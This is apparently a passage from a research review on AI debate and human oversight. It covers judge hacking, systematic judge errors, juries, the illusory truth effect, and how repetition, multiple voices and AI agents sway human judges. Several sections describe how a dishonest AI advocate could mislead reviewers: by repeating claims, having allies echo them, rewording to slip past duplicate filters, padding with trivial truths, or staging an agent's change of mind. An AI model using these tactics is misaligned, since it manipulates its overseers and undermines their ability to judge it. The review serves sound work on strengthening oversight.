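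A newer paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), gives Bob a simpler choice. He can show that Alice's argument depends too heavily on individual parts, in which case she loses, or he can dispute a part picked at random. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 studies support the drug and lists 66 that do. If most actually don't, at least 17 of those 66 must be flawed or misreported, so disputing a random study from her list exposes her more than a quarter of the time. This version works for each question separately instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

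Persistence helps in this setting as long as it comes from the critic, Bob. The remaining difficulty is that he may need many debates to expose a lie. Over d rounds, his chance of exposing it may be as low as 1 in ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, and it takes about 190 debates to catch the liar with 95% probability. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can only ask human judges for verdicts.

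### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate the judge must read. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that a judge has to inspect to be sure of deciding correctly. In their main construction, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation. Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step he named, then its result and its two inputs. For a computation with m steps, this takes

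log₂ m + 3

bits, or 23 for about a million steps. They prove that logarithmic reading of this kind is enough for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. There is also a minimum. If the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, the judge must read at least about 20.

This matters for length limits because limiting what debaters write has a different effect from limiting what the judge reads. In this model, Alice may write millions of bits without doing harm because the judge looks at so few. The paper proves that deleting rounds the judge never consults doesn't change which side can force a win. But cutting Alice's text could remove the steps that Bob needs to check. The theory therefore supports keeping the full record and having the judge read only a small part of it, chosen by the opponent.

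The 23 bits can't be turned into a word limit, because the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error, so obfuscation never arises. A person also needs context to understand a step. In the OpenAI debates, judges were meant to concentrate on the last round but could read earlier ones to see what the claims meant, so they could still see whatever arguments a dishonest debater had accumulated there.

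### A judge who is wrong in the same place

Theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as an *oracle*, a device that answers any sufficiently small question. Even *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which replaces the two debaters with a single AI system that proves its answer interactively, keeps an oracle. The guarantees cover whether a debate reaches the right small question, so they offer no protection if the person answers it wrong.

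A judge's occasional random mistakes are manageable. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a true step 1% of the time, and a single rejection defeats the whole claim. An honest claim that has to survive 190 debates would then fail about 85% of the time. But if three judges with independent errors vote on each final step, it would fail only about 6% of the time.

Systematic mistakes are worse, because the debate narrows to the very question the judge gets wrong. A judge might believe that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) but be right about the other 127 numbers up to 128. There are 31 primes in that range, and Alice claims 32 by counting 91. Bob plays perfectly and follows the false count through seven splits to 91, but the judge rules for Alice. The judge will rule wrongly every time Alice tells this lie, so asking the same judge again won't help.

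This is judge hacking, and the 2018 paper contains a small example. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and two programs argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with debate, provided the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. The errors with random pixels were fairly scattered, but those with debate clustered on 8 and 9, where a liar could exploit them. Passing off a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues suspected that the errors clustered because debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest one couldn't point to a dark gap where an 8 would have been lit.

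Whether people make systematic errors on small steps is an open question. The 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues measured suggests that presentation can push human verdicts in a predictable direction, although their participants judged whole cases. Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats such errors as a weak point of debate and sketches a partial fix.

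### The case for a diverse jury

In 2018 Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than one. Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop the theoretical case in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, who have since tested juries of people and of models, Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and argue that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

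The prime-counting debate shows why jurors should make different mistakes. If the judge who gets 91 wrong sits on a jury with one who gets 51 wrong and another who gets 87 wrong, the majority is still right about every number. A jury of three who all get 91 wrong is no better than a single judge.

When jurors are drawn at random, the jury's accuracy depends on how many people in the pool would get the disputed step wrong. If 30% would, and they err independently, a majority of seven jurors is wrong 13% of the time. If 60% would, the majority is wrong 71% of the time, more often than a single juror. A jury therefore protects against uncommon mistakes but makes common ones more likely, and a debater trained to win will look for common ones. Juries of AI judges may have many mistakes in common, given how often the models in Kohli's study were wrong together.

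To show that the theory applies to people, experiments must find more than high average accuracy, because the judge who is right about 127 numbers in 128 already has that. They need to give judges narrow disputes with known answers while varying the context, such as the number of repeats, the length of the earlier rounds, the endorsements and the earlier refusals. Error rates should stay the same whichever side has more of this added material. The remaining errors should fall on different steps for different people, so that no step fools most of a jury. Both results also have to hold when debaters have trained against those judges, because a judge's false belief, such as that 91 is prime, does no harm until a debater discovers it.

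## Laboratory experiments on repeated statements

Repeating a statement is the simplest way to add to a case without adding information, and psychologists have measured its effect since the 1970s. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, people rate a statement as somewhat truer if they have encountered it once before (Hedges' g = 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores (their standard deviation). On a six-point truth scale, 0.37 is about a fifth of a point.

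### The standard experiment

*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes the first of these experiments, which Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino ran in 1977. Participants rated the truth of plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). They came back for two more sessions, in which half the statements were familiar and half were new. Their ratings of the familiar statements rose with each session, by as much for false statements as for true ones.

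Most later experiments have two phases, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021). People first read or hear some statements, often while doing another task, such as rating how interesting the statements are. Minutes, weeks or months later, they rate the truth of a mix of old and new statements. Researchers usually pick little-known facts, and each statement is old for some participants and new for others. Old and new statements are therefore equally plausible on average, so a difference in ratings must come from the earlier encounter. This design holds information constant better than most persuasion experiments do.

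### Why a repeated statement seems true

The usual explanation is *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take something in. A statement is easier to read the second time, and people mistake the ease for a sign of truth. A 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz supports this. They varied the colour contrast of the text without repeating any statements, and people were more likely to judge the easily legible statements true.

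How easily people process a claim is often a reasonable cue to its truth. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) note that familiar sources are more credible and that people assume there is more evidence for a claim when some of it comes to mind easily. People err when they don't notice that the ease came from repetition.

Unkelbach and Rom's *referential theory* (2017) instead holds that people judge a statement by how many of its elements they can connect in memory and how well those connections fit together. Reading "the Red Baron was a German fighter pilot" once builds or strengthens the connections, so the sentence is easier to read and more convincing the next time. The two theories agree on most predictions, and more than one process may be involved. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* used response times to break the decision into stages. People read repeated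 questions faster, leaned towards answering "true", and seemed to accumulate support for that answer more quickly.

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* challenges the idea that believing repeated statements more is a flaw. Its formal model shows that this tendency makes a person's beliefs more accurate overall, provided the source usually tells the truth. An AI advocate that repeats true and false claims alike doesn't meet that condition, but a judge may still believe its claims more when it repeats them.

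### How many verdicts change

In *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025), 166 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). They gave new statements an average of 3.64 and repeated ones 3.83. This difference of 0.19 points is a typical effect. Participants' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.46, so the effect size is about 0.42.

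That figure can make the effect on any one verdict look larger than it is. Each participant's average covers 20 statements, and these averages vary much less than single ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 1.36 in a pretest. If single ratings are roughly normally distributed, a shift of 0.19 raises the share of ratings above the middle of the scale from 54% to 60%.

Studies that counted verdicts directly found effects both smaller and larger than that estimate. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested 199 people who review problematic online content for a living. They rated 45.3% of new headlines as true and 48.5% of repeated ones, a difference of about 3 percentage points. The difference was 12 points in one experiment from *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier,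 Eliseev and Marsh, 2020), in which students who had first rated statements for interest called 50% of new falsehoods true and 62% of repeated ones.

A 2010 meta-analysis put the effect at d = 0.53, on nearly the same measure as g. The new estimate is lower mainly because it includes a statistical correction for small studies, which tend to report larger effects, partly because those that find nothing often go unpublished. In their *Supplementary Information*, Ye, Attali and colleagues give an uncorrected estimate of 0.57.

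Both meta-analyses had to fill in missing data. Henderson and colleagues abandoned their own meta-analysis because so many older papers left out basic statistics; 23 of the 51 studies in the 2010 analysis reported no standard deviations. Ye and colleagues' uncorrected estimate ranged from 0.46 to 0.65, depending on the values they filled in. *An overview of TED* lists individual ratings from 56 studies and 12,002 participants, and a shared database of this kind should reduce the problem.

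The average also conceals a great deal of variation. In the uncorrected model, true effects vary with a standard deviation of about 0.5, almost as large as the average itself. Some of this variation depends on what people did when they first met the statement and on what kind of statement it was. The revised manuscript quoted in the article's *Peer Review File* gives these estimates:

| Condition | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
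|---|---|---|
| First task: reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| First task: something unrelated to truth | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| First task: judging truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| Ordinary factual statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 |

The effect of repetition on belief didn't differ significantly between true and false statements. Repetition therefore makes people more inclined to believe a statement without making them better at telling true from false.

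### What further repeats add

The meta-analysis covers only experiments in which people had encountered each statement once before. To test the effect of more repetition, Hassan and Barber showed people true but obscure statements up to 27 times in one session, asking each time how interesting the statement was. A week later, participants rated the truth of these statements and new ones of the same kind on a scale from 1 to 6.

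| Earlier viewings | First experiment (51 people) | Second experiment (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first viewing added 0.62 points, the next eight together added 0.52, and the last eighteen added 0.09, which was not statistically significant. A formal model in which every repeat counts for the same fraction of an argument doesn't fit this pattern. A model in which each repeat counts for less than the one before comes closer.

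Hassan and Barber describe the growth as logarithmic, meaning that each further viewing adds less but the total never stops rising. A logarithmic curve fit better than a straight line, but they compared only those two shapes. A logarithmic curve through the ratings for one and nine viewings would reach 5.11 at 27 viewings, well above the observed 4.87. The effect may therefore flatten sooner than a logarithmic curve does.

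A rule that limits an advocate to ten repeats instead of twenty would accomplish little if judges respond as the participants did. The larger risk is that a judge has already seen one side's claim but not the other's, for instance because one side circulated a summary the week before. The experiment is an imperfect guide to repetition within a single document, because participants saw the repeats scattered among hundreds of other items and gave their ratings a week later. Hassan and Barber also suspect that boredom during the long first session made participants less attentive, which enlarged the effect.

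### Knowledge and individual differences

Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repeating "The fastest land animal is the leopard" makes it more believable even to people who know that the cheetah is the fastest. They proposed a model in which fluency, the ease of processing a statement, dominates knowledge. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) re-examines that model.

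In the third experiment by Brashier and colleagues, participants took a quiz at the end to show which falsehoods each person knew enough to reject. Among people who had first rated the statements for interest, repetition raised the average truth rating of these falsehoods from 2.66 to 2.95. For falsehoods they did not know enough to reject, it rose from 3.93 to 4.07. Knowledge did not prevent the shift, but even after repetition, people rated the falsehoods they could recognise well below the scale's midpoint of 3.5. An informed judge may therefore waver and still reach the right verdict. A persistent advocate has more to gain when the judge starts near the midpoint, as people often will when an AI system knows more about the subject than they do.

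Judges who are immune to repetition may be hard to identify. Calio and colleagues tested the same 166 people twice, about a week apart, with different statements. Repetition raised the ratings given by 64% of participants in the first session and 63% in the second, but these weren't consistently the same people. The correlation between a person's two scores was 0.04, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.19. Individual susceptibility may change from week to week, or the test may be too noisy to measure it. Noise explains at least part of the low correlation, because scores from two halves of the same session were also barely correlated.

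A company therefore couldn't use this test to select resistant raters. The test could still measure the group's overall bias, since the average shift was almost the same both times (0.19 and 0.18 points). Adding more raters wouldn't remove that shared shift.

### Judging accuracy at the first encounter

The finding that matters most for oversight is that repetition has much less effect on people who judged whether a statement was true when they first saw it. Brashier and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Some participants began by rating statements for interest and others by rating them for truth. Everyone then rated the truth of old and new statements. In the fourth experiment, two days passed between the phases. These are the average ratings of falsehoods on the six-point scale:

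| First task | Could recognise the falsehood: new / repeated | Could not: new / repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Rated interest | 2.67 / 2.87 | 3.96 / 4.10 |
| Rated truth | 2.61 / 2.52 | 3.91 / 4.08 |

Judging the truth of statements first removed the effect of repetition when people had the relevant knowledge. When they lacked it, repetition raised their truth ratings by 0.17 points, about as much as the 0.14-point rise among people who had first rated how interesting the statements were. Brashier and colleagues conclude that judging truth first works by prompting people to use what they already know, which doesn't help when they know nothing relevant.

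In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) used claims about invented brands, so no participant could know whether they were true. In one experiment, 527 people read the claims and later rated repeated claims as truer than new ones. In another, 519 people judged the truth of each claim when they first saw it, and repetition made no significant difference to their later ratings. Calvillo and Smelter (2020) report the same pattern for news headlines in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, with 575 participants across two experiments.

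Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember having marked a claim as true or false and rely on that memory instead of fluency. If so, the protection should fade as they forget. Their test came after only ten arithmetic problems, which took about 50 seconds, but they cite an earlier experiment in which the effect of repetition returned after a week. In a second experiment by Calio and colleagues, 116 students rated the truth of the same statements twice, eight days apart, and gave higher ratings the second time.

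Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Brashier and colleagues also found the effect for unfamiliar facts when they tested people immediately. The protection seems dependable when judges can check a claim against their own knowledge, but otherwise it appears only in some experiments and may not last.

### Which judges of AI have this protection

Lin and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to paid raters. They divided 239 content moderators into two groups. One group first rated headlines for interest, and the other first rated them for accuracy. In the interest group, repetition raised later accuracy ratings of false headlines by about 0.09 points on a six-point scale. Starting with accuracy ratings reduced this effect by 0.15 points (interval 0.02 to 0.28), enough to cancel it. Larger samples of the public in India and the Philippines gave similar results.

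Professional experience alone did not protect the moderators. But the experiment compared accuracy ratings with interest ratings, not with the moderators' usual work. A moderator deciding whether to remove a post may already be thinking about its accuracy, or only about whether it breaks a rule against harassment.

Similar differences arise among people who oversee AI. Participants in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues judged the two main claims before the debaters began. They didn't rate the supporting claims in the speeches, which a debater could repeat. An RLHF rater choosing the better answer may be thinking about tone or completeness. Asking the rater to check each factual claim first would come closer to the protected condition.

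When an AI agent appeals a decision, much depends on who reviews the appeal. The reviewer who ruled on the original request has already evaluated the agent's argument, but a colleague who only saw it in a log may find it familiar without having evaluated it. People who skim long records of AI activity are much like the participants who simply read the statements, the group that showed the largest effect in the meta-analysis.

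Asking for an early accuracy judgment adds little time. In the first experiment by Brashier and colleagues, people took an average of 5.6 seconds to rate a statement for truth and 4.1 seconds to rate it for interest. But if people are protected from the effect of repetition because they remember their first verdict, they may also stick to that verdict when it was wrong. A working system would need to record the judge's reasons along with the rating, so that the verdict could change in response to new evidence but not to repetition alone.

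### Warnings, labels and money

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to tell judges beforehand that some claims will be false. According to a reviewer's summary in the *Peer Review File*, Jalbert and colleagues found that warnings worked only when people received them before first seeing the statements. A warning just before the final ratings made no difference. According to Brashier and colleagues, the early warning cut the effect of repetition in half.

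Ye and colleagues, however, found no significant benefit from warnings at either stage. The average effect of repetition was 0.34 with an early warning and 0.44 without one. That comparison is weak because, for 162 of the 366 effects, they could not tell whether participants had received an early warning. More recent experiments in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026) support the view that early warnings reduce the effect of repetition.

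Navarrete and colleagues also placed unfamiliar statements among obviously true or obviously false ones. People rated the unfamiliar statements higher when the surrounding statements were obviously true, whether or not they had seen the unfamiliar ones before. An advocate might exploit this by surrounding one doubtful claim with many correct but trivial ones. A limit on repetition wouldn't stop that, because the added claims aren't repeats.

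Marking particular claims as false can do more than a general warning. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect of repetition after different kinds of marking:

| How participants learned that a claim was false or doubtful | Effect (g) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Correction after the first phase | −0.90 | 7 |
| Correction straight after their own rating | −0.58 | 2 |
| Unreliable source | −0.21 | 16 |
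| Wording such as "it is unlikely that" | 0.01 | 10 |
| A "false" label | 0.27 | 5 |

A negative number means that people rated repeated claims as less true than new ones. Most rows are based on few results, so the ranking is tentative. It suggests that repetition sways reviewers less when they learn that an agent's earlier claim was false than when they only see a label on it.

Knowing that a text is trying to persuade may not be enough either. Bell and colleagues labelled some product claims as advertising, in white letters on a bright red background, and others as the results of scientific studies. When people had only read the claims, the labels made no significant difference to later truth ratings. It also didn't matter whether advertising made up 20% or 60% of what they read. Labelling a submission as the work of an AI advocate could be equally ineffective unless the judge also has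 to evaluate its claims.

Repetition swayed people even when they were offered money for accuracy. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) reports experiments in which Brashier offered participants a $1 bonus. In the second, she reminded them of the bonus repeatedly, and the effect persisted. A dollar is a small sum, but Enke and Zimmermann also found that higher pay barely reduced double-counting.

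### When advocates repeat an argument

People in these experiments usually have no reason to think that anyone is trying to persuade them. When they do, repetition can backfire. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which Koch and Zerback gave people a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times. The statistical analysis suggested that repetition made the claim more believable, but also lowered belief by making readers trust the speaker less and see the interview as an attempt to persuade them. Because these effects partly cancelled out, researchers who looked only at the overall change in belief could conclude that repetition did nothing.

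In the late 1970s and 1980s, Cacioppo and Petty presented people with the same full persuasive argument several times. Agreement could rise at first and then fall. A second hearing gives people more time to think about an argument, which helps a strong one but exposes the faults of a weak one. With more repetitions, listeners grow tired of the argument and start to think of objections.

Advertising researchers call this decline *wear-out*. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which attitudes towards an advertisement improved for up to about ten exposures and then worsened. Truth ratings in their own research showed no such decline even after 27 viewings, perhaps because the statements weren't meant to sell anything.

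The quality of the argument therefore matters in a way it can't for a bare statement. A second hearing may help a judge who uses it to look for mistakes, but a judge who skims may notice only that the argument sounds familiar. Wear-out can't be relied on to protect judges either, because it depends on their noticing the repetition, and a language model can easily reword the same point each time.

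### From trivia to verdicts

Trivia experiments can show that seeing a statement before is enough to shift belief, even without new evidence or social pressure, but they don't measure how large the shift would be for a judge who reads evidence and hears an opponent. Participants in the standard experiment see a single sentence without supporting reasons, can't ask questions, and usually know too little to form a firm view. The effect is smaller for news headlines, which suggests that it may shrink with more realistic material. Ye and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how the material was selected, since researchers chose trivia for its ambiguity but often didn't choose headlines that way.

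Judges also compare two sides, and both can repeat themselves. Nearly all the experiments mix repeated statements with new ones, so the familiar ones stand out. Only 5 of the 366 effects come from experiments in which one group rated only repeated statements and another only new ones. The average for those five was 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, so it is unclear whether the effect occurs without the contrast. If it doesn't, equal repetition by both sides might largely cancel out, and a rule on repetition should prioritize equality between the sides over brevity. An experiment could test this by having judges read the same dispute with repeated statements on one side, both sides or neither.

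A shift of a fifth of a point can decide a close case, though it will seldom overturn a clear one. If the 3.2-percentage-point change among Lin's content moderators held across 10,000 verdicts, about 320 would change, nearly all in favour of the repeated claim.

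## Laboratory experiments on one voice and many voices

In most truth-effect experiments, the trivia statements aren't attributed to anyone. In AI oversight, claims usually have a source, and an advocate with allies can have a different speaker repeat a claim each time. If allies persuade only because the judge hears the claim more often, the advocate could do as well by repeating it alone. But if the number of speakers has its own effect, an advocate could use allies to get around a limit on how often each party may speak. To find out whether it does, researchers have to vary the number of repetitions and the number of speakers independently.

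### One speaker, three statements

*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments on how people estimate what a group thinks. In one, 177 students read comments from a supposed focus group of five New Jersey homeowners on whether the state should preserve open land. Some read a single comment in favour. Others read three comments that made much the same point in different words, either all from one homeowner or each from a different one.

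| What participants read | Estimated support in the focus group (1 to 7) | Estimated support among New Jersey homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| One comment from one person | 4.66 | 57% |
| Three comments from one person | 5.43 | 66% |
| Three comments from three people | 6.22 | 72% |

Jim's two extra comments raised the focus-group estimate about half as much as comments from two extra people did. Weaver and colleagues report that, across their studies, one person speaking three times had on average 90% of the influence of three people. That figure seems to compare whole ratings, not the increases over a single comment. By the same calculation, Jim's single comment would have 75% of the influence of three people.

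The increases varied a good deal between experiments. When 60 students read about employees discussing whether their company should hire its next chief executive from outside, three comments from one employee had a slightly larger effect than one comment from each of three employees (6.05 against 5.60, with 4.15 for a single comment). When the students imagined themselves as consultants to the company, their willingness to recommend an outsider averaged 4.55 after three comments, whether from one employee or three, and 3.45 after one.

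In another experiment by Weaver and colleagues, 305 students read an email from a member of a fictional Belgian party who wanted a more moderate policy. Some saw two more copies of the text below it, apparently because of a quirk in the email software. These students estimated that 44% of the party agreed, compared with 38% among those who saw the email once. The difference remained among students who knew that the copies were identical and came from one person. A reviewer who reads the same endorsement three times in a log might also overestimate how many others agree, even knowing that it was duplicated.

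Familiarity with a group protected people from the effect of repetition, but only briefly. Students at Princeton knew that most of their peers opposed adding professional schools such as law or business. When they estimated overall support immediately, three comments in favour from one student didn't raise their estimate. When they first spent about five minutes on an unrelated article, the estimate was 4.37 after three comments and 3.55 after one.

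All these estimates concern how popular an opinion is, and a judge can think a view is popular without sharing it. Weaver and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty in which three arguments from one student persuaded people no better than one argument. Misjudging an opinion's popularity matters most for a judge who relies on other people's opinions, as a reviewer might when the code is unfamiliar.

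### Crossing repeats with sources

In 2012, Foster and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from that of the number of sources. Participants watched a short video of an electrician stealing from a client's house and then read three witness reports. A false detail, such as the wrong colour for a cap, appeared in either one report or all three, and the reports were attributed to either one witness or three. Repeating a false detail made participants' memory less accurate, but attributing the reports to more witnesses made no difference.

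In *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase...*, O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with a television drama about a bank robbery. Participants later chose between the true and false versions of each detail, so guessing would give 50%. In the first experiment, which used written interviews, they chose correctly for 56% of the details misreported in one interview and 46% of those misreported in all three. They were correct 49% of the time with one witness and 52% with three.

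People can easily overlook a number on a cover sheet, so the second experiment used videos in which three actresses with different hair, voices and mannerisms played the witnesses. Repetition lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%, while the number of witnesses again made almost no difference (58% and 57%). The repetition effect was less certain than in the first experiment, because it shrank to a statistically insignificant three percentage points in a comparison where the single mentions were spread across all three interviews.

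O'Donnell and colleagues then pooled the available results. Repetition had an effect of g = 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.59) across 19 effect sizes, and the number of sources had an effect of −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.15) across eight. All eight come from their own experiments and those of Foster and colleagues, which share a design, so they provide little evidence about other settings. The evidence that participants noticed the witnesses is also incomplete. When asked how many had been interviewed, participants answered 8.4 on average when the truth was one or three, apparently because they misunderstood the question.

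False details also made people worse at judging how reliable their own answers were. For details that the interviews had not misreported, participants who felt more confident were more often right. For misreported details in the first experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance at every level of confidence. Weighting raters by their confidence, one of the rules AISI suggests, could therefore fail when an advocate has misled them.

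The pattern seen in eyewitness memory tests also appears when people judge truth. In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio (2024) showed people real news headlines, mixed in with many others, and later asked them to rate how true the headlines seemed on a six-point scale. In their second experiment, each repeated headline appeared three times beside a photograph of the person who had shared it. The average rating was 3.66 for new headlines, 3.81 for those one person had shared three times and 3.79 for those three people had shared.

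In the third experiment, the three people used different wordings, taken from different news outlets, because identical posts might have looked copied. Ratings were 3.82 for three people with three wordings and 3.81 for one person with one wording. The upper end of the confidence interval was an advantage of 0.08 points for the three people. Rewording alone also made no difference, as the first experiment had found. A filter that deletes only word-for-word duplicates would therefore miss reworded repeats that are just as effective.

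Participants remembered sources poorly. On average, they thought that 1.8 people had shared the headlines from one person and that 2.1 people had shared the headlines from three. But even the third of participants who remembered best didn't believe the headlines from three people more than those from one. Participants also estimated that nearly the same share of social media users would believe each kind of headline, 60.0% for one source and 59.9% for three.

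In Weaver's focus group, by contrast, three people clearly had more influence than one. To explain this, Pillai and Fazio suggest that judges notice a consensus when the agreeing opinions appear side by side, but go by familiarity when they meet the opinions separately, because they would then have to reconstruct the consensus from memory. If so, extra allies should help an advocate most when their endorsements appear together on the page where the judge decides. If the endorsements are spread over a week of logs, the allies may add little to what one persistent agent could achieve alone.

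### Many reports from one origin

Even when judges can easily see that sources agree, they have to ask what the agreement is based on. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave people five short news articles about Japan's economy, four optimistic and one pessimistic. The optimistic articles each cited a different expert for some readers and all cited the same expert for others. A baseline group read only one article on each side. Participants then rated their agreement with the optimistic view from 0 to 100.

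Yousif and colleagues varied this design in four further experiments. The table gives the number of points by which each group exceeded its baseline:

| Material | Four origins | One shared origin |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, with readers identifying the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
| News articles, counting only readers who had said beforehand that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
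| Reports of a bear on a school campus | 23 | 4 |

In the first four rows, the difference between the columns was not statistically significant. The student essays are the most informative case, because students can't check an economic forecast and every optimistic essay contained the same six facts. In the fourth row, readers failed to apply a principle they had just endorsed. But that result is weaker than it looks, because an experiment with about 40 people in each group could easily have missed a real difference of six points.

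The exception was the claim about the bear. When four reports all traced back to one student who had seen it, people largely discounted the other three. Evidently, people can reason about shared origins when it's obvious that only one person was in a position to know. Most claims about AI systems are more like the claims about the economy. For example, the conclusion that a software change is safe rests on inference, and several reviewers could reach it separately or borrow it from one another.

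Trusting a source that many people cite can be reasonable. Yousif and colleagues note that readers may assume journalists check their experts, so four citations of one person suggest she is a good one. Readers may also doubt that four economists are independent, because all four may have used the same data. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes investigated that doubt in 2022. According to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), they reduced the illusion by telling people how the original sources had used evidence. People gave independent sources more weight only when the independence was made very clear.

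Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, tested whether people notice when claims keep coming from the same source. Participants read mock social media posts about genetically modified crops, starting with one post on each side. Nine more posts followed in groups of three, all on the same side and each from a different news outlet. For some participants every post cited a new expert, and for others every post cited the same one. Confidence rose about equally in both groups over the first three added posts, then kept rising with new experts but levelled off with the repeated one. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with posts opposing the crops.

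This is reassuring for judges who face a long run of borrowed endorsements, but the finding has limits. Connor Desai and colleagues excluded anyone in the repeated-expert group who afterwards picked out more than two experts' names, so the results describe people who had noticed the repetition. Both experiments also used a single topic on which few people hold strong views. And the levelling off came only after the repeated expert had produced the initial rise, so an advocate with three or four allies would stay within the range where people hardly distinguished one repeated expert from several different ones.

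Individuals also differ. Connor Desai and colleagues cite a study by Alister and others in which only 23% of participants consistently preferred independent sources. A small average preference for independent sources can therefore exist even when most judges don't consistently prefer them.

### When the voices belong to AI agents

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss two social issues, self-driving cars and violent video games, with one, three or five AI agents. Participants knew they were talking to AI, and each agent had its own cartoon face. The researchers wrote the arguments in advance and used the same set in every condition, so three agents took turns making the points that a single agent made alone.

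When the agents disagreed with the participants, people facing three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while people facing one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and some participants became more set in their own views. Unlike in the experiments on witnesses and headlines, the number of voices therefore mattered here, with the arguments held constant. Social pressure may explain the effect, since participants who faced several agents reported more pressure to agree and some said they wanted to fit in with the group.

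The experiment had only about 30 people in each condition, so the size of the shift is uncertain, and one of the two topics showed no significant difference. The questions also had no agreed answer. A debate judge who talks with several agents might feel similar pressure to fit in, but a reviewer who reads four endorsements in a file might not, because the reviewer isn't in a conversation.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) comes closer to the problem of copies. Participants received advice from an AI system that handled two kinds of input, and some also saw the separate output for each. Both outputs came from calls to the same model. The researchers kept the combined advice correct 75% of the time whether or not the outputs agreed, so agreement did not predict whether the advice was correct. People nevertheless followed the advice more often when they could see that the outputs agreed,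 and they caught fewer of the system's errors. Outside the laboratory, agreement between two calls may be a little more informative about correctness, though Yang and colleagues found that repeated samples from one AI judge can share nearly all their errors.

Agreement among different models is more informative. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people predicted such things as a stranger's income with advice from one, three or five simple models. Each model was right on 35 of 50 cases, but the models erred on different cases. People were more accurate with three models than with one, but five brought no further improvement. When the models largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, whereas wide disagreement confused people. One honest dissenting report may therefore protect a judge better than a long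 list of mixed opinions.

An advocate can also stage a change of mind. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a system in which one agent argues a case while a second, alongside the human participant, pretends to be persuaded. An apparent convert looks like better evidence for the case than someone who agreed from the start, because the convert seems to have resisted the argument before accepting it. If the designers scripted the conversion, it provides no evidence that the argument is sound.

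None of these experiments compares copies of one model with a group of different people making the same case, so they can't show whether the copies would sway a judge as much. The indirect evidence is mixed. The 2025 paper reviews one earlier experiment in which people didn't conform to a group of robots, another in which they did, and a finding that children yield to robots more than adults do. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that people were less willing to adopt expressions from partners they thought were AI, but more willing to adopt expressions close to what the group already used. However, participants were guessing which partners were AI, and may have guessed AI when they disliked a partner's contributions.

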